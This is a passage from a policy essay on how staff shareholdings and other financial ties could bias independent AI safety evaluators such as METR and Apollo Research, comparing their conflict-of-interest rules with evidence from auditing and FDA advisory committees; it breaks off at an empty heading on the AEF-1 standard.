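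Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behavior. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel morally free to push her own interest because she has given fair warning. Ruth could do something similar without lying. After stating on page one that she owns shares in the developer, she might feel less need to double-check a reassuring conclusion, or might word it more firmly because she expects skeptical readers.

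In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found evidence for both strategic exaggeration and this sense of moral license. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice, which offers a partial remedy. For an AI evaluation, that would mean publishing a second opinion from someone without shares alongside the first, which is more useful than a longer disclosure statement.

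Other researchers have questioned how far the coin-jar results apply to real life. The volunteers were strangers with no reputation to protect, whereas an evaluator signs her work, needs developers and governments to keep trusting her, and has colleagues who can check her results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports a similar experiment with advisers who did have to worry about their reputations. It argues that mandatory disclosure can make things worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This counts against disclosure rules, but it also suggests that reputation can limit bias in some cases where disclosure fails to. Reputation will have less of this effect in AI evaluation while outsiders lack the access to repeat the tests.

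Disclosure has also helped in some experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge these results and the argument that feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften disclosure's perverse effects. They reply that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Readers get no such signal from an expert who is honest but biased.

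In January 2002, the FDA began requiring advisory committee members to disclose more details about their conflicts of interest at meetings on specific products. Lurie and colleagues found that members gave the type of conflict, its dollar range and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor at least 94% of the time. However, the change had little effect on how many members had conflicts or how many the FDA recused. The new rules did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts for which they did so fell from 54% to 1%. This suggests that AI evaluators may also leave out details that their disclosure form does not require.

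These results concern disclosure to the people who rely on the advice. An employer that knows about Ruth's shares can recuse her instead of guessing how biased she is, so internal disclosure is useful even if the coin-jar results fully apply to published statements.

### Bias that people do not notice

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment could knowingly exaggerate. I expect most evaluators to be more honest than that, but honest people can be biased too. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. They call this "moral seduction" and use it to explain failures of the American auditing system.

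Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest believe their own biased judgments by comparing what they said publicly with what they believed privately. The experimenters linked participants to one side of a possible sale of a company, then had them assess its value. Participants then gave private judgments, with clear incentives to be objective. The bias persisted in private, which suggests that participants believed their biased assessments and were not merely telling their side what it wanted to hear.

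Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore had earlier described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of accounting. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for someone else. According to a summary of the article on Management And Accounting Web, the researchers believe that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgments, and that people cannot control such biases even when they try.

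Participants in that experiment owned no shares in the company, and merely imagining a different client was enough to bias them. This makes it more plausible that a real $2 million stake would matter. It also means that someone who spent years at the developer may keep much of their bias after selling the stake.

People are also poor judges of their own susceptibility. In a survey described by the New York Times, only 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. Barnes recalls that fear of losing her OpenAI equity did not influence her decisions. She is probably sincere, but these results are a reason not to put much weight on such self-reports from anyone.

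### Which parts of an evaluation are open to bias

Members of FDA advisory committees vote almost entirely on judgment, since they usually receive data that someone else has collected. AI evaluators produce much of their own data, and some of that work leaves little room for bias. On a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with an answer key, where the evaluators fixed the settings and the pass mark in advance, an evaluator who holds equity in the developer will get the same score as anyone else.

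She has more freedom before the test starts. She can choose a question set on which the model is likely to look safe, or leave out a type of attack she considers far-fetched. These choices are harder to check when the questions are secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of bias in rankings from private firms that keep their own test questions, especially if the firms have financial ties to the developers they rank.

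The result of an evaluation also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 10% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and with thirty it is about 96%. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model and correctly report different results. Better prompts and tools have a similar effect to more attempts. An evaluator can always find a decent reason to stop, such as a deadline, and may find it sooner when the results so far are reassuring.

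Checking for errors is another weak point. If the model does alarmingly well, Ruth may suspect a bug and spend two days looking for one. If it does badly, she may accept the result at once, although a broken tool could just as easily have caused the failure. Even if every correction she makes is right, the final result would still be biased toward finding the model safe, because she looked for errors only when the model did well.

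Drawing the conclusion takes the most judgment. Someone has to decide whether a 65% success rate on a simplified test means the model could attack a real company, and whether to call the risk "low" or "moderate". This step most resembles an FDA vote or the auditors' ambiguous accounts, so I expect the evidence from other fields to apply best here. Reviews of a developer's own safety case are nearly all judgment of this kind.

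Some of these opportunities for bias are easy to remove. Evaluators can write down the tests, the number of attempts and the stopping rule before they see any results, and can check surprising failures as carefully as surprising successes. That doesn't work for everything, since a good tester often discovers what to look for only while testing, and a plan written in advance can't settle how worried to be about a new result. Who makes the decision matters more in those cases. If an organization can't take Ruth off an evaluation entirely, she could build the tools and run tests with fixed scoring, while someone without shares in any developer decides when to stop and writes the conclusions.

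## METR's conflict policy and the disclosures in its reports

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let METR examine them from the inside, so its staff's personal finances matter more than those of staff at most other evaluators. METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, an article in Argentina's El Destape. Some of them have probably owned shares in companies that METR now assesses. Barnes, the founder, sold her OpenAI equity years ago. METR's rules determine whether her colleagues must do the same, and readers of its reports rely on METR to disclose which of them still hold equity.

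### What METR promises

METR summarizes its conflict-of-interest policy in two sentences on its About page. It says that its highest priority is to assess companies accurately and impartially, and that it will mitigate conflicts "where possible" and disclose "any unmitigated conflicts" in its reports on those assessments. The summary doesn't define a conflict or mention shares, spouses, deadlines or who decides, so a new employee with shares would need the full policy, which is a separate document, to learn whether she has to sell them.

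Suppose METR hires Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares, and wants her to assess that developer. METR could have her sell at the next tender offer and start work afterwards, or it could give the job to someone else. If it does neither, its report should mention her shares. If METR takes "where possible" literally, the phrase allows few exceptions, because even if Ruth is unable to sell, METR can nearly always take her off the assessment. The exception would matter mainly if she were the only person able to do the work, or if she supervised everyone else who could.

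Recusal is difficult for a small organization, though. METR's About page lists 25 technical staff. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes at least six pieces on Anthropic or its models and three on OpenAI published between March and November 2026. A researcher with Anthropic shares would have had to recuse themselves from all six, and one with shares in both companies from all nine. METR therefore has a practical reason to choose a milder rule, such as letting Ruth run the tests while a colleague writes the conclusions.

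That compromise may be sensible, but it exposes a weakness in promising to disclose only unmitigated conflicts. If METR regards the compromise as mitigation, the summary doesn't require it to tell readers that a shareholder ran the tests. When a report doesn't mention shares, a reader can't tell whether nobody who worked on it owns any, whether somebody does but METR considers the conflict mitigated, or whether the shares belong to somebody's spouse and METR doesn't count them.

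METR could fix this by adding a sentence to each report stating that nobody who worked on the assessment, and nobody in their households, holds shares or options in any AI developer. If somebody does, METR could give the rough amount and say what that person worked on, without publishing names. A false statement would be much more embarrassing than an omission, so METR would have a reason to check before publishing it.

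The summary also covers only assessments of companies. METR does other research, including its well-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. A finding that progress is speeding up or levelling off could affect the value of every AI developer and chip maker, probably by more than a review of one company's safety report would. A researcher with a large holding in AI shares would have a conflict of interest in that work too, which a rule limited to assessments of particular companies would not cover.

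### What METR discloses about its ties

METR is open about some of its connections to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the essayist Gyges (2026) quotes a note from a METR report saying that some METR staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". In the same note, METR says it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some developers' staff. Few organizations volunteer that their employees are friends with the people they assess, and even Gyges, a harsh critic, praises METR's candor.

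The table combines that note with what METR says on its website.

| Tie | METR's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Payment for risk assessments | METR accepts none |
| Funding from AI companies | METR has accepted none |
| Donations from frontier AI companies' employees | METR refuses them |
| Free model access and tokens | METR accepts both, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| Government money | The AI Security Institute is a supporter, and the European AI Office pays for technical assistance |
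| Social ties | Some staff have strong ties to AI companies' employees |
| Offices | METR shares a research center with some developers' staff |
| Staff shareholdings | METR promises to disclose unmitigated conflicts in its reports, and gives no figures on its About page |

The note on friendships suggests that METR may disclose conflicts that it can't remove, since it can't order staff to drop their friends. By the same logic, METR should also disclose when a researcher keeps her shares and stays on the assessment. If a METR report has a note on friendships but none on shares, it is therefore somewhat likely that no shareholder had a leading role, though an explicit statement would be better than this inference.

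AI developers give METR free tokens, the units of text that models process and developers charge for. The tokens go to METR rather than to individual staff, so they don't create a personal stake. However, METR calls them "significant" and uses them for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew them over a disputed assessment, METR's costs would also rise for its other work.

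METR also labels each assessment to show whether the company cooperated. It marks 19 of the 22 assessments in its list of risk work as partnerships, including the GPT-5 evaluation of August 2025, the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. METR did the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement.

These labels are useful for judging access, but they don't help much in identifying conflicts from share ownership. An evaluator who owned OpenAI shares would have an obvious conflict in the GPT-5 evaluation. She would also have one in the DeepSeek evaluations, where no company gave METR anything, because OpenAI could benefit if METR found a cheap rival dangerous.

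### Donations from developers' employees

METR does not accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The same notice appears on its page on the donation site Every.org. El Destape reported in mid-September 2026 that METR refused such money, so METR had this policy before its team arrived at Anthropic in October.

The words "at the direction of" close a loophole. If an Anthropic engineer gave shares to a donor-advised fund and then recommended a grant to METR, METR would have to decline the grant because the engineer had chosen where the money went. Refusing these gifts probably costs METR a lot of money, since Anthropic's employees are unusually rich and unusually worried about AI, and the company has matched many of their donations. But if METR accepted their money, its budget would depend on people whose wealth could shrink because of its findings.

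The notice refers to employees, which leaves out some people with larger stakes. Under its wording, someone who left Anthropic last month with $50 million in vested shares could give METR $5 million, and so could an outside investor, although a current Anthropic engineer can't give $50. METR can turn down a gift that looks bad, and it may have further rules for large donors, but the published notice wouldn't require it to refuse these gifts.

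METR's public position on gifts is also firmer than its public position on its own staff's shares, although the shares seem more likely to affect judgment. A researcher with $2 million in Anthropic shares has far more to lose from a report critical of Anthropic than METR would from losing a $50 donor. The difference may be partly practical, because METR can refuse a gift at any time, while an employee with shares in a private developer needs the developer's permission to sell them. That is a reason to give the employee time, or other work in the meantime, but it doesn't justify leaving the public unsure whether she has to sell.

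### The dispute of September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Two days later Kevin Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. His post on X had drawn nearly 5 million views by the time the news site Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos said it had not checked his claims.

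Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put his Anthropic stake into his foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass, Good Ventures is the main funder of a network of AI safety groups, including METR's funders. He argues that many of those funders would collapse if Anthropic did, so METR can't risk damaging the company. He concludes that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll".

METR takes no money from Anthropic, so Bass's slogan is literally false, but the argument behind it is better. An organization can depend on a company's share price through its donors even if the company never pays it, and METR's refusal of company money doesn't address this. In its policy, as quoted by Protos, METR says only that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders".

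Bass is too certain about two facts that determine how strong the dependence is. First, he says the stake is worth more than $7.7 billion. Protos reports that Forbes estimated the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, $7.7 billion is the top of the estimated range, but Bass presents it as a minimum. Second, he says the shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't list Anthropic by name. If the filing predates the May valuation, as seems likely, and the other assets have kept their value, even a $7.7 billion stake would be a little under half of the total.

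The other question is how much of this money reaches METR. METR's list of supporters includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and several pooled funds. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, are not on the list, but it ends with "many others", and the pooled funds could include their money. The list does include grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money largely on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR therefore has donors connected to Anthropic's shares, but this falls far short of showing that its budget depends on them. METR could answer that question by publishing what share of its income comes from people or foundations with large stakes in AI developers.

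Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organization. Both replies may be accurate, but neither addresses Bass's main complaint, which was about what happens to the recipients of the foundation's money if the shares fall. A philanthropist can care a great deal about that without profiting personally. One commenter pointed out to Berger that Coefficient's co-founder Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister.

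For an individual evaluator, this sort of dependence is a much weaker financial interest than owning shares. Suppose METR publishes a finding that cuts Anthropic's value by 5%. A $7.7 billion stake would lose about $385 million. Private foundations in the US generally have to pay out around 5% of their assets a year, so annual grants might fall by about $19 million. If METR received 1% of those grants, an invented figure, it would lose $190,000 a year, compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments it had just raised in six months. An employee without shares would probably never notice the loss, while Ruth would lose $100,000 of her own money.

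Bass mostly has in mind a different case, the total collapse of Anthropic. On the same assumptions, METR would then lose nearly $4 million a year, and its staff might find it harder to get their next job in AI safety because other employers in the field would have lost money too. But very few findings could destroy a company of that size, and an evaluator with one would have strong reputational and moral reasons to publish it.

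It's also unclear which way Bass expects METR to be biased. He argues that METR will protect Anthropic, and also that alarm about AI brings METR and similar groups more money. He reconciles the two by saying that alarm helps Anthropic, because it makes the models sound impressive and may lead to rules that suit the company. On that theory, reassuring and alarming reports would both help Anthropic, so no report METR could write would count as evidence against the theory.

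METR's published findings also don't show whether it is biased, because an honest evaluator or one with a mild bias in Anthropic's favor could have produced them. In its October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, although one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence. It also recommended more tests, better tracking of incidents and filtering of training data. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, much as METR and Redwood later did at OpenAI.

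Bass's post neither claims nor gives evidence that anyone at METR owns Anthropic shares. He writes that people in this community "just shuffle between organizations". A METR employee could have acquired shares that way, though Bass doesn't say so. Protos doesn't identify a shareholder at METR either. This is only weak evidence that there are none, because Anthropic is a private company that doesn't publish a list of its shareholders, and an outsider would struggle to find out. METR can ask its staff, and could publish the number who hold shares in each developer without naming them.

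Two days after Bass, Gyges made a different case, citing METR's own note about social ties, its small staff, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its staff had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. This objection is more serious than Bass's because METR concedes the central fact. METR could keep an employee from evaluating a company where her partner or housemate works, but in a field this small it would soon run out of people if it also had to exclude everyone with a friend there.

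### METR's team inside Anthropic

METR's team started work at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

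Under the heading of independence, Anthropic writes that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". This is Anthropic's own wording of the condition that Clubic and Punto Informatico reported, but it still leaves unclear whether the condition applies to people or organizations. Anthropic calls SecureBio and Accenture "evaluators" in the same announcement, which suggests organizations. But a nonprofit like METR is unlikely to own Anthropic shares, so the condition would have little effect on METR unless it also applied to the six people. The natural reading is that it should apply to them, and Anthropic could confirm this.

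Even on that reading, the condition is narrow. It concerns only shares in the company under evaluation, so somebody with $2 million in OpenAI shares could join the team evaluating Anthropic, learn about a rival's weaknesses and help write the verdict. It doesn't address a spouse's shares or the case of somebody who wants to sell and can't, although here Anthropic both asks for independence and controls the tender offer, so it could let that person sell. The word "shouldn't" also describes a good evaluator rather than setting a requirement. Clubic reports that binding agreements cover METR's team, and a condition on shares would be much stronger if it were part of them.

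Anthropic could enforce such a condition more easily than METR, which has to rely on what its employees tell it. A private company has records of who holds its shares directly, so Anthropic could check six names against them in a few minutes. The check would miss stakes held through an investment fund or by a spouse with a different surname. It also wouldn't cover shares in other developers unless they agreed to do the same.

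Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have given more thought to protecting trade secrets than to shareholdings. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, measures under discussion included having developers' employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Clubic reports that at Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

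Anthropic wants this separation to protect its secrets, but it also makes financial conflicts of interest easier to manage. If only six people have the confidential information, METR mainly has to worry about the trading and shareholdings of those six, plus anyone who supervises them or edits their report. A ban on trading AI shares is much easier to impose on a team of six than on a whole organization, and a volunteer who doesn't want to accept the ban can do other work. NDTV's account of the terms doesn't mention any limit on trading. METR may have its own limit, and it would be wise to publish it because Anthropic may be close to a stock-market listing.

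The arrangement makes other personal conflicts worse. The six now work beside Anthropic's staff every day, so the social ties that METR already discloses will probably grow. Anthropic also sees their work and hires people with their skills, so one of them could receive a job offer, probably with equity, before the report is finished. Barring the team from discussing jobs with Anthropic during the assignment and for a year afterwards would remove most of the incentive this creates. Because the rule would limit the evaluators' job options, METR might have to pay them more to accept it.

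The redaction terms shouldn't stop METR from disclosing its evaluators' personal holdings. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information that the two sides agreed on in advance, and an evaluator's own shareholding is not plausibly an Anthropic trade secret. METR said that its report would describe the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, and it could disclose personal holdings there too, including holdings in Anthropic's competitors.

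Holdings in competitors became a more practical problem on 16 November, when METR also signed an agreement with OpenAI. If the companies insist on separate teams, METR will have to divide a small staff that includes former employees of both. The obvious way to avoid a conflict is to assign former OpenAI employees to Anthropic and former Anthropic employees to OpenAI. But anyone who still owns shares in their old employer would then have a reason to be harsh on its competitor, instead of a reason to be lenient on the old employer. Anthropic's condition, as published, would allow this.

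## Apollo Research's recusal rule and what other evaluators publish

Apollo Research signed its agreement with OpenAI on the same day as METR but has published a plainer conflict-of-interest rule for its staff. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, a blog post of 26 November 2025, Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organization it is evaluating from that evaluation. METR promises to mitigate conflicts "where possible", whereas Apollo allows no exception and mentions no waiver.

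Under this rule, Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares, could join Apollo and keep the shares, but she couldn't work on that developer's models. The rule would apply from her first day, and she wouldn't have to wait for the developer to hold a tender offer.

Apollo publishes three other rules on conflicts. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, work that would misrepresent its research, and miscellaneous grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Unlike METR, it generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. Recusing Ruth would take her personal stake in the developer out of the evaluation, but her colleagues would still be testing a paying client's model.

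### What Apollo leaves open

Apollo Research describes these rules as "some details" of an internal policy, so the full policy may answer questions that the public version does not. The main question is what counts as a financial interest. Shares in the developer obviously count, and options probably do. Small index-fund holdings presumably don't, since otherwise Apollo would have to recuse nearly everyone. It is unclear whether a job offer counts.

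The phrase "considered to have" implies that somebody makes a judgment, but Apollo doesn't say who. In a small company it may well be the chief executive, who would also have to judge their own holdings.

Apollo doesn't mention spouses either, and whether the rule covers a spouse's shares could depend on where the employee lives. By May 2026 Apollo had an office in San Francisco. In California, shares that one spouse earns during the marriage generally belong to both, so an employee married to an OpenAI engineer may legally own half of those shares. In England, where Apollo also has staff, marriage alone doesn't make the employee an owner. Read literally, the rule could bar the California employee from running a test but allow an English colleague in the same position to run it, although both households would lose the same amount from a bad result.

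The rule covers only the organization under evaluation, so someone with OpenAI shares could test Anthropic's models. Anthropic's condition for its embedded evaluators allows the same.

Apollo also doesn't promise to tell clients or readers about a recusal. That matters less than it would at METR, because if the recusal is complete, no shareholder worked on the report. But readers can't tell whether Apollo recused one person or half the team, or whether the chief executive was among them. Apollo could state in each report how many people it recused and what their roles were.

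*Editorial standards and ethics*, published by the news outlet Transformer, bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from directly covering that company. The reporter may still write about competitors or the wider industry, but Transformer always discloses the conflict in the article. Its staff may not own individual stocks in companies it covers, bet on those stocks' movements, or own AI-related funds. The ownership rules would be harsher on evaluators, who are more likely than journalists to arrive with shares they can't sell, but evaluators could easily copy the rules on spouses and competitors.

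Apollo's security norms should make its recusals more effective. Apollo limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, controls access by role, and starts every new project at its highest level of secrecy. If it applies these norms to recused staff, they won't see the test results and so can't trade on them.

### Recusal in an invented team of twelve

Suppose an evaluator has twelve researchers who can test advanced models, three of whom have enough experience to lead a test. Each test takes six people, including a lead. Four of the twelve, including Ruth and one other lead, are former employees of developer A who own shares in it. A fifth, who isn't a lead, is married to someone with shares in A. Two more, including the third lead, own shares only in developer B. The table shows how many people could work on each developer's model under three versions of a recusal rule.

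| Who steps aside | Available to test A | Available to test B |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who owns shares in the developer under test | 8, including 1 lead | 10, including 2 leads |
| The same, counting spouses' shares | 7, including 1 lead | 10, including 2 leads |
| Anyone with shares in either developer, counting spouses' shares | 5, with no lead | 5, with no lead |

Under the first version, which is closest to Apollo's wording, the only lead available to test A owns shares in B, even though the evaluator seems to have plenty of people. If both developers send a model in the same week, the evaluator needs all twelve researchers. The four who own shares in A can't test A, so they all have to test B, where they make up two thirds of the team and one of them has to lead. Shareholders in a competitor then lead both tests, which the rule allows.

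The strictest version prevents this, but then the evaluator can't test either model. It could hire or borrow a lead who has no shares. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests subcontracting and consortia for auditors who lack the necessary expertise, and the same arrangements could fill gaps left by recusal. Otherwise the evaluator has to turn down the work. Kalkar and colleagues expect some verification organizations to be individual consultancies, and a sole consultant with shares in the developer would always have to turn the work down.

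Recusal removes expertise as well as staff, because the four who own shares in A used to work there and know its systems best. Before the test begins, they could teach their colleagues how such systems usually work, as long as they don't help design the test or see the results.

If no suitable replacement exists, the evaluator could let Ruth work on the test and have someone without shares review it. The research organization RAND did something similar for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), whose authors had disclosed financial and institutional interests. Before peer review began, RAND gave the full disclosure statement to the reviewers, who had no financial interest in organizations the recommendations could affect. It asked these reviewers, who could demand changes, whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favored the conflicted parties, and whether the evidence supported the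 recommendations. The reviewer of an AI evaluation would also need the test records, because the final report wouldn't show when Ruth had stopped looking.

Recusal doesn't work for an interest that everyone shares, because nobody is left to take over the work. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit that had housed it, and becoming a public benefit corporation. A company can pay employees in its own shares. If Apollo does so, each employee will have a small personal interest in keeping its clients happy.

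### When the chief executive owns the shares

Now suppose Ruth is the chief executive of the same invented evaluator. She steps aside from the test of developer A, so she runs no tests and writes none of the report. She still negotiates the contract, sets the budget, decides her researchers' pay and approves whatever the organization publishes.

The budget alone could change the result. If Ruth pays for ten attempts at a hacking test instead of thirty, her researchers are less likely to see the model succeed. She might make the cut for an ordinary reason, such as being short of money that month, and the researchers might honestly report that they saw no break-in.

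Her staff may also soften the report without being asked, because they know that she owns $2 million in A's shares and decides on their promotions. A junior researcher may prefer "moderate" to "high" when the evidence could support either.

For her recusal to work, Ruth would have to hand over her authority as well as the testing. A deputy without shares in any developer could agree the scope and budget with A and approve the report. For this work, the deputy would answer to the board rather than to Ruth, and the board would set the deputy's pay. The evaluator could tell A about the arrangement at the start so that A's executives don't take complaints about the draft to Ruth.

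This is manageable for one short test. But if A provides 40% of the evaluator's income, Ruth would have to stay out of 40% of the business for as long as she holds the shares. She couldn't properly decide whether to charge A more or drop it as a client. She should then sell the shares at the first opportunity or let someone else run the organization. A sensible recusal rule would be stricter for executives than for researchers, but Apollo's published rule doesn't distinguish between them. It's also unclear whether "any individual" includes members of Apollo's board of directors and board of advisors.

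### What other evaluators publish

No public rule on staff shares was found for the other evaluators in the table below, but the checks were uneven. "Nothing found" means that a search or a reading of the named page turned up no rule, which is not evidence that the organization has none. "Not checked" means that nobody looked for a rule.

| Evaluator | Page and date | Public policy on staff conflicts | Covers personal equity | Requires disclosure, recusal or sale |
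|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Published norms, checked 4 December 2026 | Yes, in summary | Yes, as a "financial interest" | Recusal |
| Epoch AI | Funding page, copy of 1 November 2026 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| AVERI | Launch post only, January 2026 | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Redwood Research | One search, own site not checked | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
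| Transluce | One search, own site not checked | Nothing found | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Staff rules not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| SecureBio | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Irregular, a security company | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Vals AI, a benchmarking company | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

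Some of these organizations publish a lot about their own finances. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs the FrontierMath benchmark, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, such as the $80,000 it received from Sentinel Bio in September 2024, and most paid work worth at least $30,000. Its clients and partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. These lists do not show whether anyone who works on FrontierMath owns shares in a company whose models are tested on it.

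Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its own funds in "semiconductor and AI stocks", within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the investments would pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most. That makes sense as a hedge, because an AI boom would give Epoch more money just when more people needed its data. The investments give individual employees only a weak financial interest, since they don't own the portfolio. But Epoch would find it awkward to forbid its staff to buy AI stocks while holding them itself. Its funding page doesn't list the size of the investment.

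AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is mainly a think tank on auditing, though it also plans pilot audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include several current non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies, and that no donor provides most of its money. METR would refuse donations from the current employees. AVERI has also shown interest in rules for individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which its staff led, calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. AVERI's director of standards lists conflict-of-interest standards as a sample project for trainees at MATS, a research training program, according to the MATS page *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*.

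*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including people from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Epoch. Brundage and colleagues note that the authors don't necessarily endorse every claim, and they don't speak for their employers. But any of those employers could publish a short policy on staff shares now, without waiting for a mandate.

A gap in one organization's conflict-of-interest rules can affect another's report. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a joint report, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. METR promises to disclose unmitigated conflicts in its reports on companies, but its public summary doesn't make clear whether this covers co-authors from other organizations. With only three investigators, one person's holdings could matter a great deal. Partners on a joint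 report could avoid the problem by applying the stricter organization's rule to everyone.

Transluce, which also signed with OpenAI in November, has former Google DeepMind researchers on its technical staff. Google usually pays employees partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. If any of these researchers still own shares, Transluce could require them to sell before they test a Google model. They would not have to wait for a tender offer, because Alphabet is publicly traded.

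Faculty is in a different position because it belongs to Accenture, a large listed company. Accenture has a practice built around Anthropic's model Claude and plans to train about 30,000 employees to use it, according to Anthropic. A Faculty tester with Accenture shares therefore has an indirect interest in that partnership, but it is probably tiny because Accenture works with many other businesses. Owning Anthropic shares directly would matter far more. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that many details of how embedded evaluation would operate were still being worked out. Rules on staff shares would be a sensible addition.

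US tax filings offer a partial way to check the nonprofits. On the full version of Form 990, an annual return open to the public, larger charities report whether they have a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether officers, directors and key employees must disclose possible conflicts each year, and whether the organization enforces the policy. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that works with AI developers, offers its returns for 2022 to 2024 for download in *We are committed to transparency*. A "yes" on the form would show that a policy exists, but not whether it covers an ordinary researcher's shares in OpenAI. Companies such as Apollo and Faculty don't file the form.

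Searches found no statement of a personal holding from anyone at the organizations in the table, but Miles Brundage, AVERI's co-founder, was the only person searched for by name. Fortune (2026) describes him as a well-known former policy researcher at OpenAI, and he writes that he hopes AVERI will benefit from "the practical experiences I had at OpenAI". One search found no statement about whether he has, or ever had, equity in the company. He may have sold it years ago, like Barnes, or never had any. A brief statement from him would be useful because AVERI wants to shape the rules under which others will audit OpenAI.

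## The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a shared standard that covers conflicts of interest. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. A year later the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that its questions miss job offers, shares held by siblings and several other conflicts.

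### The Forum and its members

Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The chair is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and a former acting director of CAISI. NPR calls the Forum an industry group, so AEF-1 is a code that evaluators wrote for their own industry.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, counts twelve member organizations, including Transluce, METR, Guidelight and CDT (the Center for Democracy and Technology). According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, speakers at the launch event in San Diego also came from AVERI, RAND and SecureBio, but these organizations aren't necessarily members.

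In that first post, dated 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman argues that most members are closely tied to the AI industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. His examples include Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding advisor at Transluce, and Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Dattani's two roles are both at evaluators, so they give him no stake in a developer. Hedley's old job is more relevant because OpenAI might have paid him in equity, but the biography Bak-Coleman quotes doesn't mention any.

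AEF-1 has no legal force, but METR included an AEF-1 checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The White House accord didn't specify how independent reviews should work, according to Reuters. If the Forum doesn't already require members to publish a completed checklist with each evaluation, it could start doing so without waiting for a law.

### What AEF-1 requires

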